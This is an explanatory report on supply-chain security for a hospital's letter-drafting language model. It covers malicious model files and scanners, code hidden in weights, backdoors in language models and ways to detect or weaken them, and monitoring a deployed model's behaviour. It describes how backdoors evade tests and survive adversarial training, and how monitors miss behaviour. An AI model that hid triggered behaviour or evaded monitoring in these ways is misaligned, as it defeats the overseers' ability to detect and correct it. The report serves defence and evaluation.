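### Malicious files on model hubs

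Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and watched what each did to the computer. They found 23 malicious files, about one in 3,400. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used a similar method on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all from Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the 105,000 models scanned. They continued scanning there until 19 August and found another 105 among 224,164 models.

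These rates are probably too low, because the test misses any model that does nothing harmful while it runs. Ali and Case also ran four other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected everything the scanners flagged. This brought the number of malicious models to eight, five of which their own method had found.

Many files that researchers count as malicious would do little damage. Of the 84 malicious models in the *PickleBall* collection, 16 only print a message, presumably because someone wanted to show that the method works. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer and had 108 downloads in the three days before they detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside addresses.

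### What scanners catch

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions that an attacker might use. Ali and Case compared four of these scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs the model in isolation and reports harmful actions. The last column covers published methods of getting pickle-based files past scanners.

| Scanner | Caught, of 41 malicious models from Hugging Face | Caught, of 84 malicious models in *PickleBall* | False alarms, of 252 harmless models | Caught, of 25 evasion methods |
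|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 | 14 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 | 18 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 | 19 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 | 25 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is meaningless, because the researchers used it to find those 41 models. The other scanners, except Fickling, did much better on the *PickleBall* collection than on the recent uploads. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that scanners do well on that collection because its malicious models are old and developers have had time to add rules for them.

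Fickling's results depend heavily on how people use it. Digregorio and colleagues tested an earlier version on nearly the same collection, and it missed nothing but raised false alarms on 96 of 254 harmless models. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would badly misjudge the tool.

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious models are so rare. In the subset of 10,000, the four scanners together flagged 565 models, and 557 of them were harmless. Staff would have to investigate about 70 harmless models for every malicious one. Qin and colleagues also found false alarms on Hugging Face itself, where all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample were benign. Most used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use.

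Scanners can also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 170 artificial test files and grouped near-identical ones, leaving 135 cases with a known answer. ModelScan gave a verdict in only 49.6% of cases, though all of those verdicts were correct. ModelAudit always gave a verdict and caught every malicious case, but it raised false alarms on 60 of the 65 harmless ones. If the hospital's software treats the absence of a warning as a pass, it could approve files that the scanner never finished reading.

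Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by having a language model judge how a file uses each suspicious function. Their scanner caught all 92 malicious test models and raised false alarms on 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. When they switched to a different language model, the scanner missed 24 of the 92, though most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations. An organisation using such a scanner would therefore have to retest it whenever the language model changed.

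These results support the agencies' warning that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". They also suggest that refusing pickle files is more reliable than sorting good ones from bad, at least when a safetensors version exists.

### Code hidden in the weights

Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. The agencies call this stegomalware, from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary. Changing the last few digits of a weight usually makes almost no difference to the model's output, so an attacker can store pieces of a program in those digits. One bit in each of seven billion weights would hold 875 megabytes, far more than most malware needs.

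Antivirus software often looks for known sequences of bytes, but here the pieces of hidden data are scattered through gigabytes of numbers that look random anyway. The agencies also warn that antivirus software may not check weights at all. Safetensors doesn't help, because the hidden data are still valid numbers.

However, the hidden program can't start by itself. It needs other code to assemble and run it, such as a pickle instruction, a script supplied with the model or malware already on the computer. Using safetensors and refusing unreviewed scripts therefore blocks two of the ways to start it. All 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found used formats that can run code when someone loads or uses the model, so this simpler attack seems the more immediate concern.

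*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) shows that data can be hidden in the order of a large language model's weights. A layer adds up contributions from many units, and the total is the same in any order. Someone can therefore rearrange the units, along with their connections, so that the order encodes a message and the model behaves as before. In theory the method loses no performance, and it needs no retraining.

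The agencies suggest removing hidden code by pruning, compressing or fine-tuning the model. Pruning deletes weights or sets them to zero, compression often rounds them, and fine-tuning adjusts them slightly. Each can destroy some of the digits that store the hidden program, but it can also remove information the model uses, which is why the agencies warn that these methods can reduce the model's performance. *MEASER* (2025) reports that an existing detection method missed its hidden payloads and that overwriting enough low-order digits to remove them damaged the model.

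Compression and fine-tuning can also weaken the model's built-in protections, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, and fine-tuning through a separate adapter file removes nothing.

Rearranging the weights again avoids both problems. Wood and Stringer showed that a defender can move every weight without changing the model's behaviour, whereas earlier methods left many weights in place. Moving them all would scramble a hidden program that depends on the weights' positions, even if the defender didn't know it was there. This seems a better remedy than pruning if convenient tools become available.

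### Taking in a new release

The agencies don't describe model intake as one procedure. In NCSC-NZ's edition, the advice on quarantine is in the chapter on data, and the advice on model registries is in the chapter on models. An organisation has to combine the two, and the same quarantine makes sense for both data and models.

Suppose St Anne's has already approved OpenScribe-7B release 3, and the developer publishes release 4. The weights are in safetensors, but this time the download includes a Python script and a small pickle file of training settings. The agencies advise treating everything from the web as untrusted, so staff put the download on a separate machine that can't reach patient records or the hospital's network. They check the signature, which is valid.

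The scanner flags the pickle file. The warning is probably false, but the file holds training settings that nobody needs to draft letters, so staff delete it without investigating. They can't delete the script, because the model needs it to prepare text. A programmer reads it and finds that it only expands abbreviations. If nobody at the hospital could review the script, staff should ask the developer for a version that works with a standard library, or stay with release 3.

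Staff then disconnect the machine from the internet and load the model, watching for attempts to open connections or read unrelated files. This can catch what the scanner missed, though malicious code may wait for a date or an input that never occurs in the test. Next they test how the model behaves.

The agencies tell organisations to move data out of quarantine only after verifying "a base level of security", but don't define that level. St Anne's should write its own rules before the download arrives, when nobody is in a hurry to use it. For example, it could reject any release with an unfinished scan or an unreviewed script.

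A hospital could also hold each new release for a week, though the agencies don't suggest this. The remote-control model that Ali and Case found had been online for three days, so a hospital that waited a week might have learned of the danger before using the model. Waiting would be a mistake if the release fixed an urgent security flaw.

If release 4 passes, staff add it to the model registry. The agencies don't say what each entry should contain. A useful entry would give the release number, the signer, the hashes and the version of the loading software. Because staff deleted one file, the folder no longer matches the developer's signed list, so the hospital should sign its own list of the remaining files.

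The letter service must then load the model from the hospital's approved copy. If it requests the latest version from Hugging Face, release 5 could go into use without any of these checks. St Anne's fine-tuned version of release 4 needs its own tests and entry.

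## Testing a model for hidden behaviour before approval

St Anne's copy of release 4 now has a valid signature and files that are safe to load. Staff still have to find out how the model behaves, including on letters nobody at the hospital has thought of. The eight agencies tell organisations to test each new version before approving it, and suggest several techniques that might expose a backdoor or weaken one.

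### Checking drafts against old letters

In NCSC-NZ's edition, the agencies ask for performance tests at the start and periodically afterwards. They treat a difference from expected results as a possible sign of poisoning or drift, but don't say how many tests to run or how large a difference matters. Staff at St Anne's might give release 4 the notes behind 500 old discharge letters, compare its drafts with the letters doctors signed, and count the missing allergies and wrong doses.

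A test on 500 letters would quickly expose availability poisoning, but targeted poisoning is easier to miss. If it affects one group of patients and only four of the letters concern that group, staff could mistake two bad drafts for chance errors. They should therefore include enough letters about each group of patients in the test.

The agencies warn that the comparison would be "invalid" if someone had poisoned the reference data too. This can happen without an intruder if, for example, St Anne's saves time by using release 3's drafts as its reference. If the developer trained both releases on the same poisoned data, both might leave out the same allergy, and the drafts would match. Letters that doctors wrote before the hospital used any model are a safer reference, provided staff store the letters' hashes separately.

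Backdoors barely affect a model's scores on ordinary performance tests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean ones fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. The backdoored models' average scores on four standard tests stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models' scores. Scores on one of the four, the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10% in some models, and the researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning. But they found the shifts by comparing each model with a clean version, which a buyer doesn't have.

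### The odds of missing a trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in a fraction p of possible test inputs, and testers choose n inputs independently. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
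| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3 million |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by p. By the same rule, if 10,000 drafts all come back clean, St Anne's can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one letter in 3,300 would set off a backdoor.

A trigger that is rare in the tests can still be common in an attack, because an attacker can supply it on purpose, for example in a referral from another clinic. A trigger that turned up only by accident, in one letter in a million, would hardly matter, because a hospital that writes 100,000 letters a year would meet it about once a decade.

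The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the backdoor always fires, that staff recognise the result and that the tests are independent. Staff can easily overlook a missing allergy in a fluent letter. Ten thousand letters from one ward, all written to the same template, provide much less evidence than 10,000 varied ones.

On the other hand, a backdoored model often responds to more than the exact trigger its attacker chose. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models with random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A vertical bar alone was enough, and one could easily appear in a hospital's table of test results. Some larger models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*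 (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off the harmful responses. The true p may therefore be much higher than the attacker intended, but a tester can't know by how much.

### Asking a second model

The agencies recommend using ensembles to check models as well as data. St Anne's can't afford to train several models, but it could run OpenScribe alongside another developer's model and review the letters where they disagree. Two sound models will word the same letter differently, so St Anne's would have to compare facts, such as medicines and doses, rather than wording.

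The second model helps only if it doesn't share the backdoor. Two developers may have crawled the same poisoned pages, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. One model may also be derived from the other, which a good inventory would show.

Using independent models doesn't change the odds in the table, because their outputs will match until a test letter contains the trigger. But nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, so staff can run many more tests. The agencies admit that ensembles need more resources and may not be practical for lower-risk uses. For St Anne's, a second model that checks only the allergies might be worth the money.

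### A backdoor that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a dishonest company could train a model for a client and leave a backdoor that the client could never detect. The example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The paper gives two ways to plant such a backdoor, with different strengths.

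The first works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool the hospital uses to verify OpenScribe's files. The company adds a small signature checker to the network. The checker treats part of each application as a message and some minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network and approves the loan. Only the company has the private key, so only it can tell an applicant which digits to write.

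The proof assumes, as almost all modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do, no efficient program without the key can find even one application that the original and backdoored classifiers treat differently. The p in the table is then so small that no feasible number of tests would help. Someone who inspected the network might notice the added checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

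The second construction is hidden even from an inspector with the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer draws the first set of weights at random and doesn't change them afterwards. The dishonest company draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a regular pattern in a secret direction. It otherwise runs the agreed training program on the agreed data. In the first kind of network, adding the secret to any input reverses the decision.

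For that network, telling the false randomness from real randomness is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, the family of problems that some quantum-resistant signatures rely on for their security. Unlike the first construction, this one lets anyone who sees one altered input next to its original work out the secret and use it on other inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so no scanner can certify every possible model as clean. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than this proof, which does not show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are hard to find. The second construction also does not cover large language models, whose developers adjust all the layers by gradient descent, the repeated small corrections that make up training.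 The researchers left open whether a backdoor of that kind could survive such training.

Both constructions also require an attacker who builds the network or chooses its random numbers, and someone who posts poisoned comments on websites can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines what an attacker who can only poison training data can achieve. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, where a label marks whether an input should trigger the backdoor.

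Kaneko argues that if an attacker needs 1,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and obtain a model that has learned the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to teach. His experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

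This doesn't help St Anne's before approval, because the hospital has no letters labelled as triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them. His result would be more useful after an incident, when investigators have collected some triggered letters and want to recognise new variants. It also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key or write directly to the weights.

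### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Older detection methods tried to reconstruct the trigger by adjusting an input until the model misbehaved. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that this works poorly on language models because text changes in whole tokens rather than smoothly, and the tester usually doesn't know what output to search for. A method called BAIT looks for the attacker's output instead. It gives the model an ordinary prompt and a possible first token of the output, and checks whether the model keeps completing the same sentence. This can work when the attacker's output is a fixed reply, but some harmful outputs, such as a hospital letter with one allergy missing, have no fixed wording.

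Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, start from the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in stages:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. It searches the resulting text for strings that keep recurring.
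3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the pieces as possible triggers.

In the third stage, the scanner looks for three signs: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from what the model would otherwise write. The tester needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or the bad behaviour.

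The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes the false-alarm rate as low. Thirteen models are too few to establish that, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about one time in eighteen.

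Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released version on 18 models poisoned through their training data to produce biased content on certain tasks, with no explicit trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them. Its median suspicion score was 0.14 for the poisoned models and 0.17 for eight clean ones, so no threshold would have separated the two groups. On a public model with an explicit trigger, the scanner ranked the true trigger first and gave a score of 0.86.

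However, the text that the scanner extracted from each of the 18 poisoned models contained fragments of the biased content, which the scanner ignored because it was searching for triggers. A person reading that text might have become suspicious, so the extraction stage could be useful to a hospital even when the final score is low.

Models don't always reproduce memorised examples so readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was only close to the trigger and would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers did not run Microsoft's full procedure with its 510 settings, so this is evidence against the idea behind the first stage more than a test of the scanner. Their own method,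 which compares the internal activity of two models, made the one related text stand out from the rest.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also assumed that attackers plant the backdoor during fine-tuning. This assumption covers a stranger who modifies OpenScribe and uploads it again. Poisoned web pages in the pretraining data are a different case, because developers train the model on so much other text afterwards.

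### When the tester knows what to fear

A hospital knows some of the behaviour it doesn't want from a model, such as missing a patient's allergies. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender with this kind of knowledge and access to the model's weights, but without the training data, a clean copy of the model or any hint of the trigger. Their models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters and had four kinds of backdoor. When the trigger was present, a model might comply with harmful requests, call a dangerous message safe, turn negative in tone, or criticise a particular person.

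The simplest method did best. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that searched by optimisation never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them.

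These figures overstate how well the search would work in practice, because the researchers had included the planted trigger among the 24,000 candidates. They show that a tester would often recognise a trigger after trying it, but a real tester may never try it. The full search takes about 3.6 million responses for a one-token trigger, and testing every possible pair of the same tokens would take about 86 billion.

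Some models also misbehave so easily that the trigger doesn't stand out. In one safety classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, 97% of random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe. Hughes and colleagues filtered out most of these false leads by measuring how much a token weakened the link between the input and the weights behind the normal behaviour. They also point out that a hospital should be wary of such a model even if nobody has tampered with it.

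Some triggers based on meaning are easier for testers to find than others. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried well-known politicians would have found this backdoor. But the backdoor that made a model criticise one person had no trigger word apart from the person, so only a tester who already suspected the target would think to check. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model that plays down the side effects of one company's drug.

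In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to find the trigger for a known bad behaviour, where the trigger was based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Detection from internal activity is much easier when testers already have the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a fixed string made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German, and the models' internal features separated prompts containing the string from other prompts almost perfectly.

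The results are easier to compare side by side.

| Test | Backdoor | What the tester knew | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed reply | Neither trigger nor behaviour | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| The same scanner in *Localize-and-Detect* | Biased content, no explicit trigger | Neither | 0 of 18 models | Clean models scored slightly higher than poisoned ones |
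| Hughes and colleagues, token search | Four kinds | The behaviour, with the trigger among the candidates | Ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many in models that are easy to jailbreak |
| *LLM Forensics* | Switch of language | The trigger | Nearly all triggered prompts | Very few |

The agencies expect tools that explain a model's internal workings to become important for identifying poisoning, and they describe the field as still evolving. That seems about right, because Microsoft's scanner is the only method in the table that has worked for a hospital that knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and mainly on backdoors that produce a fixed reply.

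### Weakening a backdoor without finding it

Testers might be able to weaken a backdoor they can't find. The agencies recommend adversarial training, in which developers use a second model to produce unusual training examples, and write that this makes a model more resistant to poisoned data. They also call pruning, compression and fine-tuning "effective techniques" against malicious modifications.

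An experiment from 2024 had already cast doubt on the first of these claims. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with further training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. One plausible explanation is that the models learned to behave well on everything except the true trigger. Adversarial training can still help a model handle unusual inputs that nobody planted, which is the other purpose the agencies give for it.

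Later work was somewhat more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a variant called targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. In the models tested, this method removed backdoors more effectively without needing to know the trigger.

Pruning gives uneven results. Hughes and colleagues removed parts of their backdoored models, then measured how often the trigger still worked and how the models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 0.25.

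| Backdoor and pruning | Trigger works | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests, unpruned | 21% | about 0.58 |
| Same, half the attention heads or layers of one type removed | 7 to 10% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Same, half of all weights removed | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone, unpruned | 46% | 0.58 |
| Same, half the heads or layers removed | 26% | 0.44 |
| Same, 90% removed | 61 to 81% | 0.24 |

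In the last row, the model had lost all measurable knowledge and the backdoor worked better than before. Even the best result for the first backdoor left a model that St Anne's could hardly use for discharge letters. The agencies' warning that performance often suffers seems too mild, at least for pruning deep enough to matter in this experiment.

Fine-tuning on the hospital's own letters is cheaper, but a determined supplier could prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. A supplier who did this to the whole model would reveal the tampering, because St Anne's fine-tuning would have no effect. But most natural versions of their signature backdoor also resist gradient descent, so the rest of the model could learn normally while the backdoor stayed in place.

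### Rules without a pass mark

The eight agencies don't specify how to test for hidden behaviour, how many tests to run or what result should stop approval. They write that poisoning can be hard to detect "before testing", which readers may take to mean that testing makes it easy. Their advice to judge security tools for oneself is sound, but a hospital would still have to work out why the same scanner can detect 36 of 41 backdoored models in one experiment and none of 18 in another.

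ETSI is firmer about who must test. Developers "shall" test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and organisations that deploy a model "shall" test it before deployment with the developer's support. Both must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This prevents buyers from relying only on the supplier's published scores, but a backdoored model would probably get the same scores again.

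The standard doesn't set a method or threshold for these tests either. Going by the wording alone, St Anne's could draft ten letters, record that they looked fine and claim to have tested before deployment. ETSI refers readers to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for assessing conformance, and to a guide, TR 104 128, for examples of how to apply the standard.

ETSI comes closest to addressing backdoors when it recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs give operators or users "unintended influence over the system". A backdoor trigger would give someone such influence, but an attacker who poisoned a web page may be neither an operator nor a user, so it's unclear whether the provision covers that attack. ETSI also recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills, and a hospital would almost certainly need them for any of the methods in this section.

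A universal pass mark would be premature because the results depend so much on the kind of backdoor. The standard could still require testers to report what they looked for, how many inputs they tried and what their method can catch. To measure what the method can catch, St Anne's could have a specialist plant ten harmless backdoors in copies of OpenScribe, such as one that adds an odd greeting when a certain phrase appears, and ask a separate team to find them. If the team finds six, staff can record that figure beside the approval in the model registry.

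## Monitoring a model's behaviour in use

If the specialists' test team finds six of ten planted backdoors, it could easily have missed a real one. Once release 4 is in service, doctors will give it notes that no tester thought of, and staff at St Anne's can watch what it does with them. Behavioural monitoring means continuing to observe a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions to detect unexpected behaviour. The agencies and ETSI all recommend it, but none sets a threshold for raising an alarm.

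### What to record and compare

| Document | Record | Compare or watch for | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states, errors | Drift, very frequent or repetitive inputs, changed settings | Automatic alerts, blocking users, rollback |
| *AI Data Security* | Inputs and outputs | Accuracy over time; new data against training data | Find the data responsible, update the model |
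| Eight-nation guidance | Inputs and outputs | Results against trusted reference data; outliers | Follow an incident response plan |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | System and user actions | Unexpected behaviour, sudden or gradual changes | Follow incident and recovery plans |

ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an operator could conform without reading them.

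User actions are particularly useful to a hospital, because doctors correct the drafts anyway. If staff record each time a doctor adds a missing allergy, they get a running measure of quality with almost no extra work. But if doctors come to trust the model and read less carefully, they will make fewer corrections, and the drafts will seem to be improving.

NSA and its partners don't define "intermediate states". If they mean the model's internal activity, the logs would be very large. Suppose OpenScribe-7B has 32 layers and each produces 4,096 two-byte numbers for every token. That is about 262 kilobytes per token, or 524 megabytes for a letter and its notes totalling 2,000 tokens. For 100,000 letters a year, the hospital would need about 52 terabytes, while the notes and drafts would take a few gigabytes. ETSI's version is more practical because it recommends monitoring internal states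 only where this would help with security.

The 2024 guidance also excludes organisations that use AI systems deployed by somebody else. It applies to the letter model, which St Anne's runs itself, but not to the dictation service, where the hospital can log only what it sends and receives.

### From baseline to rollback

St Anne's drafts about 8,300 letters a month. Suppose that in the first month of release 4, doctors added a missing allergy to 1% of the drafts, or about 83. Staff can use that rate as a baseline for later months. NCSC-NZ and the other agencies want operators to protect such comparison data from tampering, so staff should store a hash of the data separately, as they do for the test letters. They should also keep the results of the tests before approval, because any fault the model already had in its first month would be included in the baseline and seem normal.

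One Monday, doctors add allergies to 16 of about 270 drafts, where the baseline would lead staff to expect three. The monitoring software sends an alert. The documents leave the investigation to the operator, but staff could proceed like this:

1. Hash the weights that are running and compare them with the model registry. A mismatch means that somebody has changed or replaced the model.
2. Compare the settings and standing instructions with the approved ones. NSA and its partners recommend watching these for unauthorised changes.
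3. Run the approval test again. If the drafts are as good as before, the notes coming in have probably changed and the model has not.
4. Read the faulty drafts and find out which ward or program supplied the notes.

Patients could come to harm while staff investigate, so it may be better to roll back the model first and investigate afterwards. NSA and its partners tell operators to prepare for automatic rollback to the "last known good state", and to be able to block suspicious users or, in a major incident, cut all incoming connections. ETSI requires tested plans for incidents and recovery, but only recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state.

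Going back to release 3 helps only if release 4 introduced the fault. If a ward's software has stopped sending allergy data, release 3 will leave out allergies too. Rollback also does not help if both releases share a backdoor, and it does not correct letters that have already gone out. The hospital needs its logs to find those letters.

### Does a sudden change mean an attack?

*AI Data Security*, by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners, gives a rule of thumb for telling drift from an attack. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want quick and large effects.

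The rule works in simple cases. If St Anne's patients grow older over several years, the average number of medicines per letter will rise gradually, which is drift. If an intruder replaces the model's weights one night and the drafts are much worse the next morning, the change is abrupt and the cause is an attack.

But the agencies' own first example of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, is an exception to the rule. Suppose the hospital's notes include the distance to each patient's home, which the model uses to suggest where to hold follow-up appointments. The average distance has been 12 for years, and on Monday it is 19.3. The change is abrupt, but no attacker is involved. Staff can recognise the cause because every distance has gone up by the same factor, about 1.61. They still have to fix it quickly, since the model may now suggest the wrong clinic.

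The rule can also lead staff to mistake an attack for drift. If St Anne's fine-tunes its model every month on recent letters, someone with access to those letters could add a few bad ones each time. The model would get worse slowly, and staff would apply the agencies' remedy for drift, which is to retrain regularly on the latest data, and so train the model on more poisoned letters.

A backdoor may cause no visible change. If an attacker triggers it in five letters a month and each omits an allergy, the monthly count of omissions rises from about 83 to 88. A count that size commonly varies by about nine in either direction by chance, so nobody looking at the monthly figure would notice the attack.

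The rule also doesn't account for how common each cause is. If a hospital had twenty abrupt changes a year from software updates and altered data feeds, and one from an attacker, an abrupt change would have about a 5% chance of being an attack. These numbers are invented, and the agencies give none, but ordinary updates are surely more common than attacks at most hospitals. An abrupt change is a good reason to investigate quickly, but it is poor evidence about who caused it.

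### A drift test with 200 letters

The agencies recommend "meaningful statistical methods" for comparing data but don't name any. The chi-squared test, a common choice, compares the number of cases in each category with the number expected from the baseline.

Suppose staff sort letters by how many medicines they list, and take 200 letters at random from the past week.

| Medicines listed | Baseline share | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)² ÷ expected |
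|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 30% | 60 | 45 | 3.75 |
| 3 to 5 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 20% | 40 | 55 | 5.63 |

The last column adds up to about 9.4. With three categories, if nothing had changed, a total above 5.99 would occur less than 5% of the time, and a total of 9.4 or more about 0.9% of the time. Staff therefore have fairly good evidence that the mix of letters has changed. They don't yet know why, because a new ward for elderly patients would produce the same result as a model that invents medicines.

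With large samples, the test becomes too sensitive and detects changes that hardly matter. If the hospital compared 20,000 letters and found shares of 29%, 50% and 21%, the total would be 16.7, which looks like much stronger evidence than before, even though no share changed by more than one percentage point. Staff should decide beforehand how large a change is worth investigating.

A hospital that tests twenty measures every week at the 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm a week, even if nothing changes.

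The agencies suggest comparing training data with "test data", by which they presumably mean live inputs. The term usually refers to examples that developers set aside before deployment, and comparing those would reveal nothing about what arrives afterwards. St Anne's can compare live inputs with its 4,000 fine-tuning letters, but not with OpenScribe's original training data, which it has never seen.

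### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Drift tests examine many requests together. To catch a single malicious request, such as one containing a backdoor's trigger, a monitor has to check each request separately, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, ten of them malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it will raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day.

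| Malicious requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Even perfect detection barely raises the share of alerts that are real, because that share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate. A buyer should therefore ask about the false-alarm rate first, since it matters more than the detection rate and a vendor that advertises only "90% detection" has omitted it.

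A second check can reduce the number of alerts staff have to review. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about eighteen alerts will remain, about eight of them true. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar language models.

The problem is smaller for St Anne's. With 100,000 letters a year, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms, or two a week. The share of alerts that were real would be just as low, but someone could easily read two letters a week. After a year of false alarms, though, that person might stop reading carefully.

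OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents at a much larger scale. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories (records of everything an agent did on a task) over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced at least 10,000 alerts at that level, so OpenAI must have set the threshold far more strictly. But the lack of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

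The system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending. That would be soon enough for a draft waiting for a doctor's approval, but too late for a letter a model had already sent.

### How well monitors work

The eight agencies write that monitoring inputs and outputs can identify prompt injection, in which a model mistakes part of its input for an instruction. They also write that unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. They cite no detection rates for prompt injection or backdoors.

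Developers publish some measurements of their monitors, but these are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report. All three give figures for how well their monitors detect harmful behaviour, but they use different tasks and settings, and no standard benchmark exists. Davies and Bearman also point out that outside testers have found gaps in which activity the monitors cover, and even a monitor with an excellent detection rate can't catch harmful behaviour in requests it never sees.

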